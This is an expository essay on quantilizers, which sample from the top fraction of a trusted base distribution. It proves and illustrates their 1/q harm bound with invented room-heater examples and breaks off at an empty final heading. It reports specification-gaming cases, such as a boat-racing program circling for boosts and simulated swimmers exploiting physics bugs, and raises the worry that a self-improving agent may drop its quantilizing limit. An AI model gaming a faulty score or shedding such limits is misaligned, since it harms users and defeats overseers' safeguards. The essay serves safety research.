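# Quantilizers and human designs: how far sampling from a safe base distribution limits harm

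## Design by automated search when safety requirements are left unstated

A quantilizer picks an option at random from the best-scoring fraction of a probability distribution that somebody already trusts, such as the distribution of things people normally do, whereas an ordinary optimizer takes the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its main attraction is a guarantee that even harm nobody has thought to measure will be, on average, at most a fixed multiple of the harm from the trusted distribution. Engineering design is a natural place to try this, because engineers already use programs to search for designs and large collections of human designs might serve as the trusted distribution.

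### How a search program picks a design

A search program needs a way to generate candidates and a way to rank them. The engineer first describes the product as a list of adjustable features. For an electric room heater, these might include the gauge of the heating wire, the gap between the wire and the casing, and whether it has a switch that cuts the power when the heater overheats. Each complete setting of the features is one candidate design, written x. The engineer then defines an objective, the *score* s(x), as a number that a simulation or prototype test can produce. The program proposes candidates, scores them, keeps the high scorers, alters them and repeats.

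Evolutionary algorithms follow this loop. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program copies a data structure that encodes a candidate, perturbs the copies at random, and breeds from those that do best on a "fitness function", the field's name for a score. A researcher who wants a stable gait for a legged robot might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls. The score can also come from physical measurement. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real reprogrammable chip and measured each candidate circuit's performance on the chip itself. The search went beyond conventional design methods and produced a highly efficient circuit.

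That reach is a major reason to use such a program. It also causes trouble, because the program has only the score to separate good candidates from bad ones.

### What happens to a requirement that the score omits

Suppose the heater's score is heat output per unit cost. The overheat switch adds cost but no heat, so removing it from any design raises the score, and a thorough search will end up with no switch. The same goes for thick insulation on the cable. The search works correctly in both cases, but the engineer took safety for granted and left it out of the score.

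Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, the score depends on only J of them (J < L), and a resource constraint forces trade-offs among all L. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its floor in that state. As in the argument about the switch, if a missing attribute were still above its floor, the program could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a scored attribute and get a higher score, so the search could not have finished.

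This alone doesn't establish that anything bad happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal", and some floors are harmless. For example, a heater whose score omits colour may just be an ugly colour. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the result is harmful. Suppose that, for every level of human utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is closed and bounded. Then, for any chosen level, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that optimization ends at or below that level. Utility can still rise along the way. In their example of a content recommender whose score includes only two of four valued attributes, overall utility rises before it falls, so a short trial of the optimizer could look successful.

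The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the point informally some years earlier, writing in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Edge instantiation*, an essay that builds on Russell's remark, adds that the highest-scoring solution systematically tends toward such extremes, so the problem differs from ordinary ambiguity in the instructions.

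Russell's claim is qualified by the word "often", however. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the claim as likely when the program drives a scored variable to unusual values, but finds it much less obvious when the scored variables need only reach plausible ones. For example, the search is less likely to sacrifice a heater's overheat switch if the specification is 1.5 kilowatts at last year's cost than if it is as much heat as possible for the money. The outcome also depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between a measure and the goal behind it, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves. When the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are uncommon but not vanishingly so, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

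In engineering, an automated search seems likely to sacrifice safety requirements that are left unstated, because safety features usually compete with performance for money or space. The harm can be serious. In the worst case, a design without overheat protection causes a fire.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have recorded many cases of this. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites a program trained on a boat-racing game that drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. He also cites simulated creatures, evolved for speed, that grew large legs and fell over, and simulated swimmers that got free energy from errors in the physics code. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such surprises and sorted them into four categories, one of which is misspecified fitness functions. They chose the 32 from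 90 submissions to an open call for anecdotes, so the collection is good evidence that this happens to competent researchers but almost no evidence of how often.

When somebody can name a missing requirement, the right remedy is to add it to the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, a person who revises the objective at regular intervals can end up better off. But somebody has to notice a problem before they can correct it, and a bench test won't reveal that a joint will work loose after four winters. Quantilization is meant to give engineers some protection when requirements are still missing after they have written down everything they could think of.

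### Taylor's proposal

Taylor posted the definition of a quantilizer online on 28 September 2015, according to LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*. *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* followed in the proceedings of the 2016 AAAI workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Its abstract, reprinted in MIRI's announcement *New paper*, gives the motivating example of a program told to make money on the stock market, with a goal that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative is to rank the actions in some distribution γ by expected utility and pick one at random from the top n per cent. If γ weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, the result is a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

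Carried over to design, with designs in place of actions, the proposal needs four quantities besides the score.

*Hidden harm* is harm that the score does not measure. Each design x has an amount of hidden harm c(x) ≥ 0. Nobody needs to be able to compute c, or even know what kind of harm it represents.

The *base distribution* γ is the probability distribution over designs from which the selection rule starts. It gives each design x a probability γ(x).

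The *base harm rate* h is the expected hidden harm of a design drawn from γ:

h = Σ γ(x) c(x), summed over all designs x.

The remaining quantity is a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. A *q-quantilizer* sorts the designs by score and goes down from the top until the designs it has passed make up probability q under γ. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to γ. If t is the score at which the count reaches q, the probability that the quantilizer picks x is

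- γ(x)/q if s(x) > t
- 0 if s(x) < t

and designs that score exactly t share whatever probability is left, again in proportion to γ. Dividing by q just makes the probabilities sum to one.

The "top tenth" here means a tenth of the probability, which can be very different from a tenth of the catalogue. If a search space contains ten thousand trivial variants of one dangerous heater, together they count only for the total probability γ gives them. As Carey notes, a 1-quantilizer reproduces γ, while a quantilizer with q near zero comes close to picking the best-scoring design among those with nonzero probability under γ.

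MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Satisficing alone doesn't specify which good-enough option to take, so it permits even the most extreme design available. A quantilizer assigns a fixed probability to every option, which makes a guarantee possible. Taylor proves that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution γ, and that for a 0.01-quantilizer the factor is at most 100. The general factor is 1/q, the *harm multiple*, and the bound holds for every non-negative cost function c.

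Taylor's January 2016 follow-up post, *Another view of quantilizers*, gives probably the best intuition for why quantilization should work. If the score is an estimate of a design's true value that is roughly right on average over γ, it can still enormously overrate a design that has a one-in-a-million probability under γ, because such a rare design hardly affects the average error. A maximizer puts all of its probability on a single design, which may well be one of these overrated ones. A quantilizer can raise a design's probability by at most a factor of 1/q, so a design that was rare under γ stays fairly rare.

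Carey calls quantilization the first formal proposal for dealing with gamed specifications. LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. MIRI also cautioned that everything depends strongly on how one specifies the base distribution γ, and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

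### An invented example: room heaters

The following numbers for heater designs are made up. The score is heat per unit cost. The hidden harm c(x) is 1 for a hazardous design and 0 for any other. The designs in γ fall into three groups.

| Designs | Score | Share of γ | Hazardous | Contribution to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | lowest | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0900% |
| Good | higher | 9.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0099% |
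| Extreme | top | 0.1% | all | 0.1000% |
| All | | 100% | | 0.1999% |

The base harm rate is therefore about 0.2%, or one hazardous heater in 500. Half of that comes from the extreme designs, although they are only one design in a thousand. These might be heaters from which a manufacturer removed every part that does not make heat.

A maximizer always picks an extreme design, because those score highest. Its expected hidden harm is 1, about 500 times the base harm rate. Restricting the maximizer to designs that people have made does not reduce this harm, because the extreme designs are among them.

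Checking the score against safety on a sample would be unlikely to reveal this problem in advance. Ordinary and good designs make up 99.9% of γ and are equally safe, so among them a higher score carries no extra risk. An inspector who examines 100 designs drawn from γ has about a 90% chance of finding no extreme design, and would then reasonably report that cheap heat does not conflict with safety.

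A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top tenth of γ, which in this example consists of exactly the good and extreme designs. It picks an extreme design one time in a hundred. The example makes things easier for the quantilizer in one respect, by stipulating γ. An engineer would have to obtain γ, most naturally from a record of human designs, such as a drawing library or a list of approved products.

### The premises of the argument

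Anyone who uses a quantilizer in this way, in the hope of getting better designs without much more danger, relies on three premises.

- The bound holds. The expected hidden harm of a q-quantilizer has to be at most h/q for the kinds of harm that engineered products cause, and under the conditions in which people would really run the program and build what comes out.
- Human designs are a safe base. A harm multiple of ten is tolerable when h is one in a million and alarming when h is one in fifty. The premise is thus a factual claim about the designs in a record and how much harm they do.
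- A model can stand in for human designs. A record holds a finite number of designs, and a program that could only return one of them would be a catalogue search. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a commentary on Taylor's paper, starts from the difficulty that nobody knows how to write a trusted base distribution down explicitly. The natural substitute it considers is a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce new ones like them, trained on what humans do. The quantilizer then starts from the model's approximation of γ, while h remains a fact about γ itself.

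## The harm bound: statement, proof and optimality

Taylor's theorem limits how much hidden harm a quantilizer can do on average. Write Q(x) for the probability that a q-quantilizer picks design x. For every cost function c that is never negative,

Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ h/q,

where h = Σ γ(x) c(x) is the base harm rate.

### The proof

Carey gives a full proof of a more general version of the theorem, which reduces to this one when the unmeasured features of a design can only do harm. The proof has three steps.

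1. No design becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. By definition, Q(x) is γ(x)/q above the threshold score t and 0 below it. Designs that score exactly t get at most γ(x)/q each, as the treatment of ties below shows. So Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every x.
2. Multiply both sides by c(x). Because c(x) is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction, and Q(x)c(x) ≤ γ(x)c(x)/q. (A hidden benefit, which would be a negative cost, breaks the proof here.)
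3. Add up over all designs. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected hidden harm and the right side becomes h/q.

The score only determines which designs are above the threshold, and step 1 holds whichever designs those are. A badly chosen score can therefore make the quantilizer useless, but it can't raise expected harm above h/q.

The cost function can also be a yes-or-no property. Let c(x) be 1 if a heater has no earth wire and 0 if it has one. If 3% of the designs in γ lack an earth wire, a 0.1-quantilizer picks such a design at most 30% of the time. The same tenfold limit holds for any other property, including one that somebody might later decide was dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples. If only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even though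 nobody has inspected the apples. With a thousand apples, a 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the hundred that score best, so the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1 in 100.

### Designs that tie at the threshold

Ties need some care because the top fraction q may end in the middle of a group of designs with equal scores. Let A be the probability under γ of scoring above t, and B the probability of scoring exactly t. Since t is the score at which the running total reaches q, A < q ≤ A + B. The designs above t use up A/q of the quantilizer's probability, which leaves (q − A)/q for the tied ones. If they share it in proportion to γ, each gets

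Q(x) = (γ(x)/q) × (q − A)/B.

The last factor is at most 1, because q ≤ A + B, so step 1 of the proof holds for tied designs too.

In the heater example, suppose all good designs have the same score and q = 0.01. Then A is 0.1%, B is 9.9%, and the last factor is 0.9/9.9, or one eleventh, so each good design gets one eleventh of the maximum probability the cap allows.

Carey, following Taylor's paper, puts tied designs in an arbitrary order, so that at most one design gets a partial share. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses the proportional rule instead. The bound and the expected score are the same either way, but the actual harm can differ. In the heater example, the 0.01-quantilizer's expected harm is 10.09% with proportional sharing, but it would be 10.99% if an arbitrary order happened to put all the hazardous good heaters first.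 The proportional rule seems preferable because file order doesn't affect which heater gets built.

### The heater example at several values of q

At q = 0.1 the quantilizer draws only good and extreme designs. Their contributions to the base harm rate add up to 0.1099%, and dividing by 0.1 gives an expected harm of about 1.1%. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

| q | Chance of an extreme design | Chance of a good design | Expected hidden harm | Bound h/q |
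|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 19.8% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 1.10% | 2.00% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% | 10.09% | 19.99% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 199.9% |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 is a reasonable trade. The chance of a good heater rises tenfold, to 99%, while expected harm rises about five and a half times. Below q = 0.1, the average score keeps rising only because the quantilizer picks more of the heaters that have lost their safety parts. By q = 0.001 it behaves exactly like a maximizer, and the bound of 199.9% is useless because the chance of a hazardous heater can't exceed 100%.

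*Embedded Agency* warns that an engineer who relaxes the acceptable level of risk will see apparent improvement along with growing danger, until a failure that may be sudden. Testing at a cautious setting gives little warning. An engineer who builds 20 heaters at q = 0.1 has about an 82% chance of seeing no extreme ones. If none appear, the engineer might reasonably try q = 0.01, where one heater in ten is extreme.

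### When harm reaches the bound

In the lower rows of the table, actual harm is about half of the bound. The reason is that only about half of h comes from designs that the quantilizer can select. Leaving ties aside, the quantilizer's expected harm is exactly

(the part of h that comes from the selected designs) / q.

The expected harm equals h/q exactly when all of the hidden harm lies in the selected fraction. If designs tie at the threshold, every harmful design must also receive its full share. If the ordinary and good heaters were flawless, the base harm rate would be 0.1%, all of it from extreme designs, and a 0.01-quantilizer would have an expected harm of 10%, equal to the bound. Therefore, no factor smaller than 1/q could bound the expected harm for every cost function.

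The quantilizer can also be safer than γ. If every hazardous heater scored below the threshold, the quantilizer would never pick one. If hazards were independent of score, its expected harm would be h for every q.

Where a real product falls in this range depends on whether more dangerous designs also tend to perform better. If safety parts reduce performance, harm is probably concentrated among the high-scoring designs, and so is nearer the top of the range. The bound is therefore likely to be nearly tight in the cases where an engineer most needs protection from an incomplete score.

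### Why no other rule does better for the same guarantee

The proof uses only the cap from step 1, so every rule that stays within the cap has the same guarantee, including sampling directly from γ. The reason to prefer the quantilizer is that it gets the highest expected score of these rules. MIRI describes it as optimal among strategies whose harm is low in this sense.

The argument starts with an engineer who knows h and nothing else about c. Let S be any selection rule, with S(x) the probability that it picks x. The *density ratio* S(x)/γ(x) is the number of times likelier x is under the rule than under the base distribution. Now imagine an adversary who sees S and then chooses the cost function, subject only to the requirement that the base harm rate equals h. The adversary's best move is to find the design x* with the highest density ratio and put all the harm there:

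c(x*) = h/γ(x*), and c(x) = 0 for every other design.

The base harm rate is then γ(x*) × h/γ(x*) = h, as required. The rule's expected harm is S(x*) × h/γ(x*), which is h times the highest density ratio. No other cost function gives a higher expected harm, because moving harm to a design with a lower ratio reduces the total, so this is the rule's worst case. It is h/q or less only if S(x) ≤ γ(x)/q for every design.

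The q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected score possible under that cap. Each design x can receive a probability of at most γ(x)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. The q-quantilizer fills the highest-scoring design to its limit, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1. Any other allocation leaves room at some design while giving probability to another with an equal or lower score. Moving probability from the second design to the first either raises the expected score or leaves it unchanged.

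Carey's proof takes an arbitrary rule, finds its highest density ratio, calls that 1/q, and shows that the q-quantilizer's expected score is at least as high. (One line of the printed proof takes an average over the rule where the argument needs an average over the base distribution. The result is unaffected.)

Suppose ordinary, good and extreme heaters score 20, 30 and 40. Consider a rule that draws an extreme design 0.9% of the time and otherwise draws from γ. Its total chance of an extreme design is about 1%, so its highest density ratio is about 10, the same as for a 0.1-quantilizer. But it picks a good heater less than 10% of the time and has an expected score of about 21.2, compared with 99% and 30.1 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

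The same result is well known in the mathematics of financial risk. The *conditional value at risk* of a loss, at level α, is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) notes that it is also the highest average loss that reweighting the cases can produce if no case may become more than 1/α times as likely. With the score in place of the loss and q in place of α, this becomes the quantilizer's optimality result, that the highest expected score under the cap is the average score of the top fraction q. Ties are also treated the same way. In the formula in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022), outcomes beyond the cut-off count in full, and outcomes exactly at it count only for the probability still needed to reach α.

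The risk formula also shows why the last row of the heater table is useless. If the hidden harm replaces the loss in the formula, the conditional value at risk is the most harm that any rule under the cap could do. For a hazard that is either present or absent, this maximum is the smaller of h/q and 100%.

The optimality result assumes that the adversary can make a single design as harmful as necessary. This is plausible if harm is measured in money or injuries, but not if it is measured as a probability, which cannot exceed 1. If harm has a ceiling, the bound still holds, but some other rule might get a better score for the same worst-case harm.

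The other assumption, that the engineer knows nothing about c beyond h, is probably more important in practice. An engineer who suspected that heaters in the extreme group were missing something could exclude the group and draw from the good designs. That would cut expected harm from 1.1% to 0.1% and lower the average score only from 30.1 to 30. The quantilizer is the best rule for an engineer without that suspicion, but I don't think the theorem gives an engineer who knows more about c any reason to prefer it over using that knowledge.

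### Choosing the fraction

If an engineer will accept expected harm of at most r, the bound guarantees that any q of at least h/r meets that limit. For the heaters, a limit of 1% gives a minimum q of about 0.2, where the actual expected harm is about 0.6%.

Otherwise the engineer has to weigh score against harm, which requires a common unit. Carey's version of the theorem handles this by adding the two together. A design's true performance is its score minus its hidden harm, and the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

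(its expected score) − h/q.

If the scores of 20, 30 and 40 are pounds of value per heater, and each hazardous heater costs £100 to put right, the base harm rate is about £0.20 per heater.

| q | Expected score | h/q | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £21.01 | £0.20 | £20.81 |
| 0.1 | £30.10 | £2.00 | £28.10 |
| 0.01 | £31.00 | £19.99 | £11.01 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.1, but the best q depends heavily on the cost of a hazard. Once the harm from a hazardous heater costs more than about £505, the best guarantee comes from q = 1, which means drawing from γ and ignoring the score. A house fire costs far more than that, so on these invented figures, an engineer who cared only about the guarantee would copy existing heaters.

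That conclusion is somewhat too pessimistic about actual performance, because only part of the hidden harm is in the top tenth. At £1,000 per hazard, the 0.1-quantilizer has a guarantee of £10.11 per heater but actually averages £19.11, while copying averages £19.01, the same as its guarantee. The engineer couldn't know this without knowing where the harm lies.

Quantilization is generally worthwhile when a moderately selective search gets most of the available improvement. If designs in the top tenth are much better than average, a harm multiple of ten may be acceptable. If the improvement comes only from the top thousandth, the multiple is a thousand, which is acceptable only if h is tiny.

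All of these calculations need a value for h, and *Embedded Agency* lists the difficulty of estimating the expected error and choosing an acceptable risk among the main weaknesses of the approach. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has a similar gap. It proves a related result for learning agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, and finds that randomizing improves the worst case there too. But somebody has to supply a threshold for its quantilizing agent, and the paper leaves open whether an agent could adapt the threshold itself.

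### Rules with no bound

A rule that always returns the same design x gives x a probability of 1, so the density ratio at x is 1/γ(x). If ten extreme heaters are equally likely under γ and together make up 0.1% of it, each has a probability of 0.01%, and a rule that always returns the same one has a harm multiple of 10,000.

It gets worse when the features of a design can vary continuously. The gap between a heater's wire and its casing could be 4 millimetres, or 4.01, or anything in between, and the probability that a draw from γ has exactly a given gap is usually zero. The density ratio of a single design is then infinite. (The quantilizer has no such trouble. It spreads its choice over the whole top fraction, and the proof goes through with integrals in place of sums.)

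Carey points out that this rules out a popular family of compromises, in which a program marks each design partly on its score and partly on its resemblance to human designs, then builds the one with the highest mark. That design may look ordinary, but the program still puts all its probability on it, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily harmful without raising h. There is no bound because the program settles on one design, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to methods that use a similar penalty to shape a whole distribution and then draw from it.

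I think real hazards often don't behave like this, because similar designs tend to be similarly harmful. If a heater with a 4 mm gap is dangerous, a heater with a 4.01 mm gap is very likely dangerous as well, and γ will include some of those neighbours. Suppose that every design in some region around x is at least as harmful as x, and that the region has probability p under γ. Then c(x) can be at most h/p, so even a rule that always picks x has a harm multiple of at most 1/p. But to use this bound, an engineer has to know something about how the hidden harm varies from one design to the next, and the quantilizer was supposed to make that unnecessary. Some hazards also change abruptly between similar designs. If two heaters are identical except that one has an overheat switch, only that one cuts out when somebody drapes a towel over it.

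Designs that γ never produces are a simpler case. Suppose a rule has probability p > 0 of picking a design x′ with γ(x′) = 0. Let the harm of x′ be m and the harm of every other design be zero. Then h is zero, but the rule's expected harm is pm, which has no upper limit because m can be arbitrarily large.

A new design might still be the safest heater anyone has drawn, but h is an average over designs that γ can produce, so it carries no information about the new one. The same problem arises if a program draws a heater by quantilization and then adjusts its dimensions to raise its score. The guarantee applies to the original heater, but the adjusted one may be a design that γ would almost never produce, or could not produce at all.

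## What the bound assumes about harm and about use

The bound h/q applies to a single draw of a complete design, but engineers will often want to choose parts separately or run the program many times. The bound accounts only for harms, while real products also have hidden benefits. Even where it holds exactly, a quantilizer is worth running only if the better score justifies the extra risk.

### Hidden benefits

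A heater can have good features that the score leaves out, such as a heavy base that makes it harder to knock over. Suppose an engineer subtracts such benefits from the harms and finds that existing heaters do very little net harm. That figure may be misleading, because a quantilizer can keep the harms and lose the benefits that offset them. Heavy bases cost money and add no heat, so designs with them score poorly and the quantilizer tends not to select them. This is also why MIRI is cautious about base distributions in which ordinary actions are often very good or very bad.

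Carey extends the bound to this case. Let k be the average net harm under γ, and suppose that no design has a hidden benefit greater than b. Then a q-quantilizer's expected net harm is at most

(k + (1 − q)b)/q.

The proof shifts the scale by adding b to the net harm of every design, so that no value is negative. The ordinary bound then applies, and the quantilizer's average on the shifted scale is at most (k + b)/q. Subtracting b gives the formula.

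If one hazardous heater counts as 1, then with k = 0.002, b = 0.01 and q = 0.1 the bound rises from 2% to 11%. Harm could get that high with an invented base distribution γ in which nine-tenths of the heaters have a heavy base, a benefit worth 0.01 each, and the other tenth have the highest scores and a net harm of 0.11 each. The average net harm over γ is 0.1 × 0.11 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.002, but a 0.1-quantilizer picks only from the harmful tenth. Even if the average net harm were zero, the bound would still be 9%.

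An engineer can avoid the correction by counting harms alone. In this example the harmful tenth gives h = 0.011, and h/q is again 11%. Records of fires and injuries are therefore a better source for h than measures of overall quality, where good designs offset bad ones. However, this method doesn't count lost benefits.

Carey proves that only plain imitation, drawing from γ itself, keeps a guarantee when harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited. Any other rule picks some design A more often than γ does and some design B less often. Suppose for simplicity that A and B are equally common under γ. An adversary can give A a harm of M and B a benefit of M. The average net harm under γ doesn't change, but the rule's expected net harm grows without limit as M grows.

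Carey also considers the case where harm has an upper limit and benefit does not. A maximizer then guarantees the top score minus the largest possible harm, while imitation guarantees the average score minus k. No rule can guarantee more than the better of these two, so a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 has no advantage. (The printed theorem is slightly stronger, but its proof supports this version.) For the heaters, with scores in pounds, imitation guarantees £20.81 and the top score is £40. The maximizer has the better guarantee only if no heater can do more than about £19 of harm, far less than the cost of a house fire.

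Most consumer products are probably close to the harms-only case. A heater can burn down a house, but it is unlikely to have a hidden benefit of similar size. Smoke alarms and medical devices are different, because a design feature that the score leaves out could save lives. The assumption fits open-ended tasks worst, because their consequences could be extremely good or extremely bad.

Carey's experiments suggest that a quantilizer can help even without a guarantee, though not reliably. They used three games in which a program received a faulty score:

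- In Mountain Car the score was how far right a car had moved, when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. The maximizer parked on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper the score was how far a simulated robot leaned forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball the score was the ordinary points total, and the hidden harm was a trick that trapped the ball between two bumpers.

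Only the pinball game met the harms-only condition, so the theorem applied only there. Quantilizers beat the maximizer on true performance in all three games. In Hopper the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than imitation, but in the other two games, including pinball, quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how much worse than imitation a quantilizer can be but doesn't guarantee that it will be better. Part of the shortfall may be learning error, because the programs had to learn human play from between 380 and 3,835 recorded games.

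### Parts chosen separately

Suppose a program quantilizes a heater's element, casing and thermostat separately, each at q = 0.1. Each part can become up to ten times as likely as under γ. If γ also chooses the parts independently, a particular combination of three can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing the whole heater at q = 0.1 would limit the multiple to 10.

Suppose a tenth of heaters have an extra-hot element, a tenth have a plastic casing and a tenth have a slow thermostat. Each choice raises the score and is harmless on its own, but a heater with all three melts. Under γ, one heater in a thousand has all three. Three separate 0.1-quantilizers produce this combination every time, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer that draws complete heaters produces it at most 1% of the time.

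The problem is likely to be worse with real human designs. A competent designer doesn't put an extra-hot element in a plastic casing, so the dangerous combination will be rarer in the record than if parts were combined at random, and may not occur at all. If it never occurs, there is no bound on the harm from choosing the parts separately, as with any design that γ cannot produce. Human designs are safe partly because designers know which parts go together, and choosing the parts separately discards that knowledge.

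Choosing q cautiously doesn't help much when there are many parts. Suppose ten spacers in a row keep the wire away from the casing, half of all spacers in γ are thin, and thin ones are cheaper. If all ten are thin, the wire touches the casing. Independent draws from γ would produce this fault once in 1,024 heaters. Quantilizing each spacer at q = 0.5, a mild setting, produces it every time.

Choosing parts separately is still strongly tempting because it gets much better scores. Suppose a heater has 100 parts with independent, normally distributed scores of equal spread, and the total score is their sum. Quantilizing every part at q = 0.1 improves the total ten times as much as quantilizing the whole heater at q = 0.1, because the improvements to the parts add up, while the spread of the total grows only with the square root of the number of parts. The extra improvement comes from combinations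 that the base distribution γ would almost never have produced.

An engineer could instead keep the overall multiple at 10 by giving each of three independent parts a q of about 0.46. This is safe in the same sense but scores slightly lower than quantilizing whole heaters. For example, with two parts whose scores are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an overall multiple of 8, the average total is 1.67 when the program quantilizes pairs and 1.65 when it quantilizes each part separately.

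Selecting each part separately is fine if every harm comes from a single part. A frayed cable, for example, is dangerous whatever the casing is made of. Total harm is then the sum of the harms from each part. Each part's harm is at most 1/q times its base value, so the ordinary bound h/q holds for the whole heater. But somebody has to know that the hidden harms add up in this way without knowing what they are.

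Harm multiples also build up when people use the program repeatedly. An engineer who runs a 0.1-quantilizer ten times and builds the result they like best can make a design up to 100 times as likely as it was under γ. The multiple can also grow more slowly, if a company gradually replaces the designs in its drawing library with the program's and then quantilizes the library again. Each round selects the top tenth of the previous round's designs, so three rounds give a multiple of 1,000 relative to the original human designs. The company can prevent this by always starting from the human designs, or it can measure h again for each new library.

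*Embedded Agency* raises a further worry about repeated use: a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper gives a partial answer. If handing decisions over to a maximizer is very unusual under γ, a quantilizer will rarely do it. The worry hardly applies to a program that designs heaters, but it could apply to one that designs control software.

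### Sequences of choices

Some programs build a design in steps, or control a process over time, so that each choice depends on earlier ones. *Quantilal control* adapts quantilization to this setting by limiting how much time the process spends in each situation, without restricting individual choices.

The process moves between states, and a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A reference policy, such as human practice, takes the place of γ. Each state s has a known score R(s) and an unknown penalty P(s) ≥ 0. Let Z(s) be the share of time that the program's policy spends in state s, with later steps possibly counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the share under the reference policy. If the average penalty under the reference policy is at most η, the best guarantee comes from the policy that maximizes

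(average of R under Z) − η × (highest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s)).

The second term is the density ratio from the ordinary bound, applied to the time spent in each state. If human operators let a furnace overheat 1% of the time and the highest ratio is 10, the program lets it overheat at most 10% of the time, however many steps the process has.

Here the bound assumes that harm adds up state by state. This assumption fails when steps that are harmless individually are dangerous together. Letting each state record everything chosen so far fixes the problem, because the last state is then the complete design and the bound covers harmful combinations again.

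When all the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best guaranteed value in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But if the state records every earlier choice, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts, so this result is of little direct use for a product with many parts.

Later work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from a reward, supports limiting states instead of actions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a faulty reward that correlates with the true one under a base policy. They prove a lower bound on improvement in the true reward for programs that are penalized when their pattern of visited states and actions departs from the base policy's. Language models trained on human feedback are usually penalized only for differences in actions. A car that steers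 one degree further left than a human at every moment differs little in its actions, but it soon leaves the road.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on actions and penalties on visited states in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, in language-model training, and in a small grid game. Penalties on visited states gave better true performance in every environment. In some environments, it was difficult to find an action penalty strength that both prevented gaming and allowed real improvement. Their penalty is softer than a cap on the highest ratio, so the results support tracking states but don't test quantilal control itself.

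*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes a simpler agent that makes only one quantilized choice. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Making a single choice avoids compounding, but the agent has to visit every dangerous state first. That is acceptable in a simulation, but in a workshop it would mean building every possible design, including the dangerous ones, before choosing one.

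### Designs and manufactured units

The bound limits expected harm per draw, but a factory may make 100,000 copies of a single design. In the heater example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks a hazardous design 1.1% of the time. If the factory drew a new design for every unit, it would almost certainly make between 1,000 and 1,200 hazardous heaters. If it draws one design and copies it, there is about a 99% chance that none are hazardous and a 1% chance that all 100,000 are. The expected number is about 1,100 either way, so the bound is the same for both policies. Most manufacturers would still not consider them equal, because copying one design carries a small chance of a recall large enough to ruin them. A single design is, however, much easier to inspect and test before production starts.

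The base harm rate h can also differ greatly depending on whether it is counted per design or per unit sold. Suppose a record holds 1,000 designs. Ten are hazardous and sold 100 units each, perhaps because customers returned them. The other 990 are safe and sold 10,000 units each. Then 1% of designs are hazardous, but only about 0.01% of units are. If the program treats all designs in the record as equally likely, h is 1%, and the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 10%. An engineer who took h from accident rates per unit sold would expect a bound of 0.1%, a hundred times too low.

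To avoid this error, γ and h need the same weighting. If the program samples designs in proportion to units sold, the rate per unit is the right one. Sampling this way would also make the design process safer in the example, because the program would rarely draw designs that sold poorly.

Total harm also depends on how many units are sold. If a human-designed heater typically sells 10,000 units and the program's cheaper one sells a million, the extra sales can multiply total harm by 100, on top of the harm multiple. An engineer who cares about total harm should define c(x) as the harm from the planned production run, and estimate h for runs of that size.

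### How much improvement a smaller q brings

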